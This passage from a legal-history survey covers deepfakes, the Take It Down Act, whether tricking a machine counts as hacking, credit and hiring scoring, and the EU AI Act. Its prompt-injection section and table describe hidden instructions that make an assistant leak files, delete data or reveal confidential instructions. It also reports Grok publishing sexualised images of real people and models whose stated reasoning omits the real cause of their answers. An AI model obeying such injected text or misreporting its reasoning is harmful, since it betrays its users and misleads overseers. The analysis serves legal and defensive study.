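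Darling's case for protecting social robots rests on human feelings and behaviour. She pointed out that laws against cruelty to animals follow human feeling more than biology, which is why many countries protect cats and horses better than fish. She also used Kant's argument that someone who is cruel to animals becomes harder in his dealings with human beings. If that is true of lifelike robots, society has a reason to forbid torturing them even though they feel nothing. But nobody has shown that abusing a robot makes a person crueller, and a similar claim about violent video games has not held up well in research. Her definition of a social robot required a body, so it leaves out Claude and ChatGPT.

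Anthropic has adopted a rule that looks like Darling's but has a different basis. On 8 October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, effective 12 November. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) explains that the ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, whereas Darling's argument works even if the machine certainly feels nothing.

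Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. If he is right, Anthropic's reason no longer holds, but Darling's is unaffected. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he had also called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. That objection is about training, and a company could ban users from tormenting a chatbot without teaching the chatbot anything about its own interests. Another of his worries does apply to Darling's argument. In an August 2025 essay he predicted that people would come to believe in AI consciousness and campaign for AI rights, and a law that treats robots like animals could encourage them.

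Anthropic's ban is a condition of use and gives Claude no legal status. The usual penalty for breaking such a condition is losing access to the service.

### The four tests

Lawyers and scholars identified the agency problem well before anyone needed to solve it. The drafters of the 1999 electronic agents rule expected software to act autonomously, and Chopra and White worked out what might go wrong when it makes purchases. Their framing was partly right. Authority is the right question for the kettle purchase, but the intentional stance was unnecessary, and Calo was right to distrust it. The remedy is mostly untested. The electronic agents rule is law nearly everywhere in the United States, but no American court has yet used agency law to decide who pays for an LLM's purchase. Courts did not visibly use the scholarship. Judge Smith relied on statutes, precedents and a dictionary, and Rivers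 relied on two Canadian cases.

Scholars such as Bryson, Diamantis and Grant correctly identified the problem when they treated legal personhood as a way for companies to escape liability. The claim that a machine might assert rights of its own is untested, since no machine has done so in court. Cofone's framing failed in the two cases where a judge could have used something like it, although he was right that having a body makes no difference. No legislature has enacted electronic persons, Bayern's company or Darling's protection for robots, so all three are untested as remedies. Scholars had some effect in Europe, where law professors on the Commission's expert group advised against electronic persons before Parliament dropped the idea. There is no sign that the American states that denied personhood to AI consulted this literature, though most of the scholars would have agreed with the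 result.

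## Forged media and inputs that trick machines

When an AI shopping assistant can spend its owner's money, a fraudster has reason to deceive either of them. In the late 2010s, legal scholars wrote a well-known paper on each kind of deception, one about people who use AI to forge recordings of others and one about people who mislead AI systems through what those systems see, hear or read. Both techniques already worked in laboratories, so the scholars didn't have to guess whether the technology would arrive.

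### The harms on Chesney and Citron's list

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording, made with machine learning, that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. The name comes from people who put celebrities' faces into sex videos. In *Deep Fakes*, Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron (2019) used it for all such forgeries. They expected the skill to spread quickly because a forger needs only knowledge and data, whereas governments can slow the spread of nuclear weapons because plutonium is scarce. A *New York Times* reporter had already put his own face on an actor's body with a desktop program and fewer than 3,000 photographs.

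Chesney and Citron expected forgers to blackmail people, fake kidnappings, humiliate women with sexual videos and wreck rivals' careers. They also feared harm to society as a whole from fake videos of soldiers murdering civilians, a false warning of a missile strike on Los Angeles, and forgeries that start riots or derail a summit. They worried most about forgeries timed for "decisional chokepoints", their term for moments when people make a choice they cannot take back. A forgery that appears the night before an election, for example, can do its damage before anyone exposes it. They wrote that such forgeries were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later".

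The last harm on the list was the "liar's dividend". As people learn that recordings can be fake, a guilty person finds it easier to dismiss a genuine one. Successful campaigns to teach the public about deepfakes increase this effect, which complicates the use of education as a remedy.

### Sexual forgeries and fraud

Chesney and Citron expected most victims of sexual forgeries to be women. In 2019 the security firm Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96 per cent of them as pornography without consent. Every person it identified in the videos on pornographic sites was a woman. Chesney and Citron were partly describing what was already happening, since their article mentions a Reddit forum for such videos that had passed 100,000 users. They went further in predicting that the practice would reach ordinary people. When the child-safety group Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans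 aged 13 to 20 for a 2025 report, one in eight knew someone who had been a target, and one in 17 had been a target themselves.

Techdirt reports that around New Year 2026, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, responded to requests by publicly posting images of real people, including children, in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Chesney and Citron had imagined an anonymous creator and a platform that hosted the creator's work, but here one company's software made the images and its sister service published them.

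Forged media has also been used for fraud. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent thieves about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. The Justice Department's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026) reports that a Florida man used AI to mimic a popular streamer's voice and defrauded investors of about $260,000 in cryptocurrency.

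### Elections

Slovakia has come closest to the election scenario. Two days before the parliamentary vote of September 2023, during a legal pause in campaigning, a fake recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to discuss rigging the result. His party lost by about five points. *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, 2024) argued that nobody can attribute the result to the recording, because voters' distrust of institutions and disinformation from politicians were already shaping the race.

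Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found signs of AI interference in only 19 of the 112 national elections they examined in 2024, and no clear evidence that it had changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. They thought most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI.

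In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed invented scandals to a representative sample of 5,750 Americans. Up to half believed the deepfake videos, but about as many believed the same scandals in text or audio. Video did not have the special power that Chesney and Citron attributed to it when they recalled that a picture is worth a thousand words.

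None of this refutes their prediction, which set no deadline beyond "sooner or later." A forgery could still decide a close election, and researchers might be unable to prove it. But the worst fears, such as a forged war atrocity or missile warning causing a catastrophe, have not come true. In March 2022, Russia's allies circulated a forged video of Ukraine's president telling his troops to surrender, but it was crude and he denied it within hours. Forgers have mostly hurt individuals, above all women and girls.

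### Testing the liar's dividend

Lawyers and politicians have tried to exploit the "liar's dividend", the chance to dismiss real evidence as fake. In 2023, in a suit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that Elon Musk had made certain statements about Autopilot in recorded interviews, arguing that he was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge found the argument "deeply troubling" and tentatively ordered Musk to testify. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had produced the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally.

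In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such denials work, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. They showed people reports of real scandals involving politicians, and some participants also read a statement in which the politician called the story misinformation. The denial raised support for the politician, even among supporters of the other party. It worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and it did not lower people's general trust in the media.

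That is close to the reverse of what Chesney and Citron described, since they worried about genuine video and audio. But the experiments took place before realistic video generators were widely available, and a viewer in 2026 has much better reason to doubt a clip. The finding on text should hold up longer than the finding on video.

### The remedies they weighed

Chesney and Citron rejected a general ban on deepfakes because it would also cover parody and art, and because the Supreme Court had held in 2012 that falsity alone does not remove First Amendment protection. They thought victims could sue for defamation or emotional distress, but only if they could identify the forger, bring him before an American court, and bear the cost and publicity of a lawsuit. They expected police to pursue only extreme cases.

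Their main proposal was that a site should keep its Section 230 immunity only if it took "reasonable steps" to prevent illegal use. To limit over-removal, they suggested capping damages, making victims notify the site before suing, and letting the rule expire unless Congress renewed it. They also wanted the president to declare a national emergency that would permit sanctions on foreigners who inject falsehoods into American politics, whether or not they used hacking. They warned that a product nobody was yet selling, a log of a customer's whole life that could provide an alibi against any forgery, would destroy privacy.

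The article's warning about bans has held up. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one under the First Amendment and the other because it conflicted with Section 230. In September 2018, before the article reached print, President Trump issued an order very similar to its sanctions proposal. The Treasury used that order in December 2024 against a Moscow organisation that had spread AI-generated disinformation about the American election. Alibi services have not become a mass product.

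Chesney and Citron were too pessimistic about the role federal agencies could play. They thought the Federal Communications Commission could do little beyond radio and television, but it also regulates telephone calls. In 2024 it fined the consultant Steve Kramer $6 million for calls in which a fake Joe Biden discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. A jury acquitted him of state criminal charges the next year.

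### The Take It Down Act

Congress gave the FTC a larger role than the article foresaw. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of real people without their consent, including AI forgeries. According to CyberScoop, prosecutors could charge individuals immediately, while platforms had a year to prepare. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026).

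James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. The Justice Department says he had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that he sent one woman and her mother 31 calls and texts in nine days, and that some messages contained AI images of the woman with male relatives. Local police charged him with misdemeanours and released him, and he continued the harassment until the FBI took over. In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years. The Act probably accounts for little of that sentence, because its maximum is two years for images of adults and three for images of children, and Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child abuse.

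His case fits the expectation that police would act only on extreme abuse. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) summarises a report by the newsletter Court Watch, which counted three successful prosecutions by July, all of men who had targeted several women. Court Watch doubted that the Act would do much about the classmate or ex-boyfriend who makes one picture. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that experts warn these cases are getting harder to prosecute.

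Authorities have had more visible success against websites. In June the Justice Department seized sites that published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In September Manhattan's district attorney took down twelve more, which held sexual images of 1,200 people (Cole, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, 2026). The FTC has warned a dozen companies whose tools undress people in photographs that they face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In September it was still asking victims to report platforms that ignore them (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

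The 48-hour rule is stricter than Chesney and Citron's standard. They quoted the view that a network with millions of daily posts cannot plausibly answer complaints "within a day or two". They also wanted users to be told why a post was removed and given a chance to object, which the Act does not require. Free speech groups fear that people will use the rule to get lawful images they dislike taken down.

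The Act punishes publication, so someone who makes a forgery and keeps it private does not break it. Minnesota tried to close that gap by restricting the tools. xAI sued over the law in July 2026, and Techdirt, a critic of the company, called the law overbroad and xAI's First Amendment argument a good one. That argument becomes much weaker if courts decide that an image generator's output is not speech.

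### Whether misleading a machine is hacking

Five people from the University of Washington, three of them computer scientists, wrote the other paper, *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). It starts from experiments in which three of the five used stickers to make an image classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The attacker never touches the car's computer. As Calo put it in Stanford CIS's *Hackers tricked a Tesla, and it's a sign of things to come*, "You're not doing it by breaking into the system."

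The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon later used against Perplexity, mainly punishes people who break into computers. It covers unauthorised access to obtain information, as well as knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorisation. Calo and his colleagues applied the statute to five invented cases, each of which has a close counterpart involving LLMs.

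| The 2018 example | A counterpart with an LLM |
|---|---|
| A hidden sound in a television advertisement makes a woman's voice assistant publish her location to an abusive ex-partner | Hidden text in an email makes an assistant send its user's files to a stranger |
| An altered stop sign makes a competitor's driverless car crash | Text on a web page makes a coding agent delete a company's data |
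| A shoplifter wears makeup that fools face recognition | An applicant hides praise for himself in a CV that software will read |
| Teenagers train a credit scorer to trust skateboarders | Someone publishes pages that a developer will collect as training data |
| An employee questions a drug-dosing model until it reveals patients' data | A user questions a chatbot until it reveals its developer's confidential instructions |

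"Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?" finds a respectable argument on both sides of each of its hypothetical cases. In one, a sound in an advertisement triggers a voice assistant. This could be hacking because the sound is a command to somebody's device, and a court had already counted jamming a police radio as a transmission. But the assistant is designed to obey voices, so the attacker arguably used an authorised route. A court had also held that a gambler was not hacking when he used a sequence of buttons that made a poker machine declare him the winner, because he had bypassed no security.

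"Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?" (2018) warns of three problems if it remains unclear whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers tricking a machine. A court that convicts someone for altering a stop sign to fool a driverless car will struggle to explain why a traveller may wear makeup to avoid facial recognition at an airport. Researchers who test systems for such weaknesses might face prosecution or lawsuits. And if tricking is not hacking, companies that expect regulators to punish only weak security against hackers have less reason to build models that are hard to trick. The paper recommends narrowing the statute, exempting research, and having the FTC scrutinise products that are too easy to fool.

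### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, which programmers named in 2022, is the LLM equivalent of the altered stop sign. An LLM receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and any document it processes as one sequence of tokens, with nothing to reliably separate instructions from reference material. An attacker can therefore put instructions in a web page or email that the model is likely to process. If the model follows them, the assistant acts for the attacker using its owner's passwords and permissions.

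SQL injection, an older attack, also uses text to smuggle commands into a database, and American prosecutors have long treated it as hacking. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 against comparing prompt injection too closely to it, because database engineers can enforce a boundary between commands and data, while LLM developers may never be able to do so completely. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in which the US standards agency NIST classifies attacks, covers prompt injection alongside attacks on image classifiers. Both publications advise engineers and do not address criminal law.

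The statute fits theft by prompt injection badly. The attacker has obtained information, but he may argue that he accessed nothing, because he only published a page that the victim's assistant visited. The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity helps him, since the court treated the user as the one with access. Charging him with transmitting a command avoids that problem, but that offence requires damage, which the statute defines as harm to the integrity or availability of data, and a copied file is still intact and available. An attacker who makes the assistant delete files is much easier to convict. A judge could still reasonably hold that an attacker who hijacks someone's assistant to open her mailbox has accessed the mailbox himself, and that seems the better reading.

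No reported decision appears to settle whether prompt injection counts as unauthorised access. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot, accused a rival of using prompt injection to extract the chatbot's confidential instructions, relying partly on the computer crime statute. It also alleged that the rival had used a doctor's credentials to get in, so a court could find unauthorised access on that more ordinary ground without ruling on prompt injection.

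The problem of deciding which tricks are acceptable has also come up in practice. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found hidden instructions in 17 research papers telling AI reviewers to give positive reviews. One professor defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by letting AI do their work. His argument is similar to the one for makeup that defeats face recognition.

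Two of the paper's recommendations have partly come about. The Supreme Court narrowed the statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a police officer who misused a database he was entitled to search had not exceeded his authorised access. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, though the policy does not stop companies from suing them.

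### Closeness to the event, and to engineers

Timing explains some of this success. Chesney and Citron posted the first version of their article in July 2018, months after face-swapping software had spread on Reddit. They were most accurate about sexual forgery, the harm they could already see, and least accurate about elections, where they considered what a forger could do rather than what persuades voters.

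"Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?" benefited from having engineers as co-authors. The team defined tricking by its mechanism, an input that misleads a model nobody has broken into, so the idea also applied to chatbots, which the paper never mentioned. A paper only about stickers on road signs would have aged worse. Stanford Law School's programme lists a former chief technologist of the FTC as the paper's discussant. Even so, the team wrote that extracting private training data required the full model, and two years later Carlini's team recovered such data from GPT-2 just by querying it. Chesney and Citron had no engineer as co-author and were still right about how fast deepfakes would spread, so working with engineers was useful but not essential.

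### The four tests

Scholars described both problems before they became common. The sexual forgeries, voice fraud and false denials that Chesney and Citron warned of have all appeared, although nobody has shown that a deepfake decided an election. Calo and his colleagues described the legal problem of prompt injection four years before the technique had a name.

The idea of tricking a machine held up because it leads lawyers to the right question about a hijacked assistant. The deepfake framing held up only in part, since it works for the victim of a forgery but assumes that the platform only hosts what others make, whereas Grok generated the content itself.

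Conditional immunity under Section 230 and FTC scrutiny of models that are easy to trick are both untested. Congress chose removal on request as the remedy, but it has been in force only since May, too short a time to show whether victims get their images taken down. Security researchers have partial protection, under a policy that a later administration could withdraw.

Some of this work already had ties to lawmaking. Citron was vice president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years to criminalize publishing intimate images without consent. The group nevertheless warned that the 48-hour rule invited abuse. "Liar's dividend" has become a standard term among researchers and journalists. "Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?" had no visible influence on *Van Buren* or the 2022 policy, both of which responded to much older complaints about the statute.

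## Rules written for scoring systems and the arrival of general-purpose models

*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* describes teenagers who mislead a credit scorer. Law professors of the 2010s wrote more about scoring systems like this one than about robots or chatbots. Lenders, employers, benefits agencies and courts were already using software to score people, so the scholars could study real failures. European lawmakers had largely the same kind of system in mind when they drafted the AI Act, and ChatGPT was released while they were still negotiating it.

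### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

Due process is the constitutional guarantee that an American government agency will give people notice and a hearing before taking away something important, such as a welfare benefit. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) showed how software could defeat that guarantee without anyone intending it. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that no law authorised. The state took about two years to correct that rule, although newspapers had reported the error. Caseworkers entered made-up data to get round the system's mistakes.

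An American agency that makes a general rule normally has to publish a draft and take comments, and an agency that decides one person's case has to hear that person. Colorado's programmers did both jobs without following either procedure. Caseworkers reviewed the computer's decisions, but Citron cited research on "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a computer's answer even when they suspect a fault. An appeal might not help either, because courts weigh the cost of extra procedure against its benefit, and an expert who can explain the software costs far more than one family's food stamps.

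She proposed that every system keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision. She also proposed that hearing officers learn about automation bias and explain in writing why they had relied on the computer. She wanted agencies to automate only decisions that fixed rules can settle, and to leave judgments about matters such as hardship to people.

Michigan soon had a similar failure. Between 2013 and 2015 its unemployment agency used software to decide which claimants to accuse of fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the accusations and found that 93 per cent were wrong.

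### Scores and disparate impact

Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, extended the argument to private companies, with credit scoring as their main example. Since 1970 Americans have had a right to inspect and correct their credit histories. Since 2003 credit bureaus have also had to disclose the score, with up to four "key factors" such as "too many revolving accounts", but these factors are common even among people with high scores. A consumer still could not tell whether paying off a debt sixty days overdue would raise her score. Citron and Pasquale called for full Federal Trade Commission access to scoring systems, licences and audits for scores used in employment, insurance and health care, and a way for consumers to try out changes and see how their scores would move.

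Solon Barocas, a specialist in the ethics of data, and Andrew Selbst worked on discrimination. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, which the Supreme Court adopted in 1971, an employer can break the law unintentionally if a hiring practice disproportionately excludes a protected group and the employer cannot justify it as job-related. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines, regulators treat a pass rate below four-fifths of another group's as a warning sign. If 50 per cent of white applicants pass a test and 30 per cent of Black applicants do, the ratio is 0.6, which is below that threshold.

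In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (July 2015), Barocas and Selbst explained to the federal employment regulator how software could produce such a result on its own. Someone has to define a "good" employee in terms a computer can measure, and each definition favours different people. They warned that if an employer had always rejected graduates of women's colleges, software trained on its past decisions would learn to reject them too. Three years later Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down graduates of two women's colleges.

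The hardest case in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) was a prediction that is accurate but still unfair. A company called Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of whether an employee would quit, but it dropped the factor because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated. Other companies kept it, and the law gave them no clear reason not to, since an employer may defend a practice by showing that it predicts performance. Barocas and Selbst concluded that a solution would take "a wholesale reexamination of the meanings of 'discrimination' and 'fairness'".

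American courts have not yet carried out that re-examination. Swisher describes the leading case in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over forty and disabled, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening software and was hired for none of them. Some rejections arrived at two in the morning. The judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination, and his disparate impact claims were still pending when Swisher's essay appeared in 2026. Those claims survive as a private suit, although President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to stop giving priority to disparate impact cases.

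Swisher points out that a plaintiff usually has to name the practice that did the harm, which is difficult when a hundred factors combine to produce a score. He proposes instead measuring how much a person's score reveals about their race, using mutual information, a quantity from information theory. This avoids having to name a practice, but the threshold would be awkward to set. In the example above, with equal numbers of Black and white applicants, passing and race share only about 0.03 bits of information out of a possible 0.97, even though the disparity plainly fails the four-fifths rule.

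### The right to an explanation

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that it would create a "right to explanation". *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, argued in 2017 that it would not.

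Wachter and colleagues distinguished two kinds of explanation. A lender can describe how its scoring works in general, including the kinds of data it uses, or it can explain one applicant's score, including which facts counted against her and how heavily. They thought the GDPR guaranteed only the general description. The words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear in the preamble, which is not binding. Lawmakers had included them in a draft of the operative articles but later removed them. The rules also cover only decisions "based solely" on automated processing, so a company might avoid them by having an employee approve each decision.

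*Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, by Selbst and Powles, relied on a different passage of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. They argued that information is meaningful only if a person without technical training can act on it, for example by working out whether she has a discrimination claim. A description too general for that would not satisfy the law, whatever lawyers called the right.

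The EU's Court of Justice has since largely sided with them. Germany's main credit agency, SCHUFA, had argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In February 2025 it ruled that an Austrian customer who had been refused a mobile phone contract costing about ten euros a month was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be.

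That last suggestion resembles the interactive scores that Citron and Pasquale had proposed, and a method that Wachter and Mittelstadt put forward with the computer scientist Chris Russell after the dispute began. Wachter and Mittelstadt lost the argument over whether the right existed, but they had a good idea of what a useful explanation would look like.

A legal right may help few people in practice. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm*, expected more from other parts of the GDPR, such as impact assessments, certification and privacy by design. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, added that individual rights in privacy law had long placed too heavy a burden on the average person. The Austrian ruling does little to answer this concern, since few people will take a dispute over a ten-euro phone contract to the EU's court in Luxembourg.

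### What changes with an LLM

All of this work assumes that a system helped to refuse someone's application for a loan, a job or a benefit. ChatGPT generated false claims that Mark Walters had embezzled money and that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, had been convicted of murdering two of his children. Neither man had applied for anything. When the privacy group noyb complained on Holmen's behalf in March 2025, it relied on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, not on any right to an explanation.

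An LLM also undermines Citron's distinction between rules and judgment. She thought agencies should not automate decisions that call for discretion, partly because software could only apply rules, but an LLM can write a fluent paragraph on whether a family's hardship deserves an exception. It also lacks an advantage she saw in software, that of treating identical cases identically. Her warning about automation bias applies with more force because caseworkers now read a well-written argument instead of a code.

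The audit trail is harder to adapt. A company can record every prompt and answer, but it cannot list the rules the model applied, because nobody wrote any. The model's own explanation is not a reliable substitute. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always the first option. Two early chat models then tended to choose the first option even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, but their written reasoning did not mention the pattern.

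The Court's suggestion about different data applies better to LLMs. Anyone can change one fact in a prompt, run both versions many times and compare the answers. Researchers test LLMs for discrimination this way by changing names.

### Swapping the names on CVs

Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington ran one such audit for *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). They took more than 500 CVs and more than 500 job descriptions from nine occupations and gave the CVs names that Americans associate with Black or white men or women. Three language models designed to match documents then ranked the CVs against the jobs. The models favoured white-associated names in 85.1 per cent of the tests and women's names in 11.1 per cent. They never favoured Black men's names over white men's.

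The older concepts apply unchanged when an employer uses a general-purpose model to rank job applicants. There is still a pool of applicants, a ranking and a comparison between groups, so the employer could face a disparate impact claim. The explanation Barocas and Selbst gave in 2015, that software learns from biased examples, is plausible for a model trained on general text.

The result does not carry over to every LLM. Jiafu An and colleagues, in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), had chat models score about 361,000 invented CVs. The models scored women higher than comparable men, and Black men lower. These differences changed the chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. If 50 per cent of one group and 47 per cent of another were hired, the ratio would be 0.94, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but across a million applications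 many people would still miss out on a job.

New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published an audit. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. A recruiter who pastes twenty CVs into a chatbot and asks for comments on them may not think of it as a hiring tool.

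### The AI Act before and after ChatGPT

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted systems by what they were for. The proposal would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. It listed others as high-risk, including hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing and migration. These areas cover most of the examples in the scholarship. Companies supplying high-risk systems would have to manage risks, check their data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The drafters wanted the people overseeing a system to watch for "automation bias", a term from psychology that Citron had used for the same worry.

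Under the 2021 text, a system's category depended on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its supplier specified in instructions, advertising and technical documents. This works for a credit scorer, which is sold for one use, but works badly for a general-purpose model, whose developer specifies almost nothing about its use. The supplier of a CV-screening program had a long list of duties, while the supplier of a chatbot that could screen CVs only had to tell people that it was a machine.

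EU member states discussed a clause on general-purpose systems in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it would mainly have confirmed that such systems were not covered merely for being general-purpose. The member states adopted a stronger version on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. The European Parliament added duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models that autumn, and negotiators reached an agreement in December.

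The final Act, in force since August 2024, has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) quotes the Act's description of such a model as one that "displays significant generality". Every developer must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

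A common estimate of that number is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3 × 10^23, a thirtieth of the threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about 37 billion parameters at a time on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. Yet a further-trained version rivalled the best American models in January 2025. The threshold is not a strict cutoff, because the Commission can designate a model below it.

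Lawmakers have since postponed the part of the Act that came from the scoring debate. The Commission proposed later dates in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on the new dates in May 2026.

| Date | What applies under the agreed timetable |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring |
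| August 2025 | Duties on developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers |
| August 2027 | The same duties for models released before August 2025 |
| December 2027, originally August 2026 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| August 2028, originally August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |

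In December 2026, the chapter that lawmakers added in a hurry is in force, but the rules that are based on a decade of research are still a year away. The new chapter does little about the problem Wilson and Caliskan measured. The code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025 lists four systemic risks that developers must always assess, and discrimination is not one of them.

Both halves of the Act apply in the case of the recruiter with twenty CVs. Someone who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use legally becomes its "provider" and takes on the provider's duties. The recruiter would have to document a model that she did not build and cannot inspect. The developer has to help her unless it has clearly prohibited that use. A sentence in the terms of service could therefore leave all of these duties to the recruiter, who is the least able to meet them.

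### Zittrain's generativity

The Commission could have anticipated this problem from an older idea. In *The Future of the Internet* (2008), Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, called a technology generative if many different kinds of people can add to it without approval and so change it in unexpected ways. The personal computer was one of his main examples. Apple did not plan the Apple II as an office machine, but businesses began buying it after two outsiders wrote a spreadsheet program for it in 1979. A regulator who had classified the Apple II by its intended purpose would have treated it as a hobby machine.

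In 2023, Cooper, Lee and colleagues applied Zittrain's five dimensions of generativity to generative AI in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*. Balkin, Grimmelmann, Lemley and Samuelson were among the contributors.

- Leverage: the technology makes hard tasks easier, such as programming or digesting long documents.
- Adaptability: the same model can translate, draft and tutor.
- Ease of mastery: people control it in ordinary language.
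- Accessibility: using it costs little, though building one from scratch is beyond all but a few institutions.
- Transferability: users can pass on a useful prompt by copying it.

Cooper and colleagues concluded that generative AI "hits the generativity jackpot", and expected it to raise legal problems as large as those raised by computers and the Internet. The overlap with Zittrain's term "generativity" is partly a coincidence, since engineers call these models generative because they produce text or images, but his concept still fits them. He explained why nobody can list a general-purpose technology's uses in advance, a point the 2021 proposal missed.

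Jonathan Zittrain also feared that viruses and other abuses would drive people from open computers to "tethered" devices that the maker can alter from a distance. ChatGPT combines features of both, since people can use it for almost any purpose, but OpenAI can change or withdraw the model behind it overnight, as it did with GPT-4o. A government can control a tethered product through the company that runs it, but it can't control a model with freely downloadable weights this way.

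Zittrain's concept offers little guidance on who should pay for harm. Calo drew on it in *Open Robotics* (2011) to propose protecting makers of open robot platforms from liability for what users did with them. That rule makes sense once a maker has lost control of the machine, but it would be generous to OpenAI in the Florida State University suits.

### Separate rules for prediction and generation

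In 2025 Barocas and Selbst returned to the subject with Jennifer Wang and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Members of the group had been influential in shaping the rules for scoring systems, but Wang and Barocas argued that many of those rules would not work for generative AI.

Audits are their clearest example. A company that builds a tool to predict loan defaults can hold back some past loans and check its predictions against what happened. This test has a clear target, covers the tool's intended uses, and gives another auditor the same result. Tests of general-purpose models have none of these advantages. Evaluators use sets of questions meant to measure broad abilities, and the results predict poorly how the model will perform in a particular office with a particular prompt. The two CV audits, for example, reached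 opposite findings on women.

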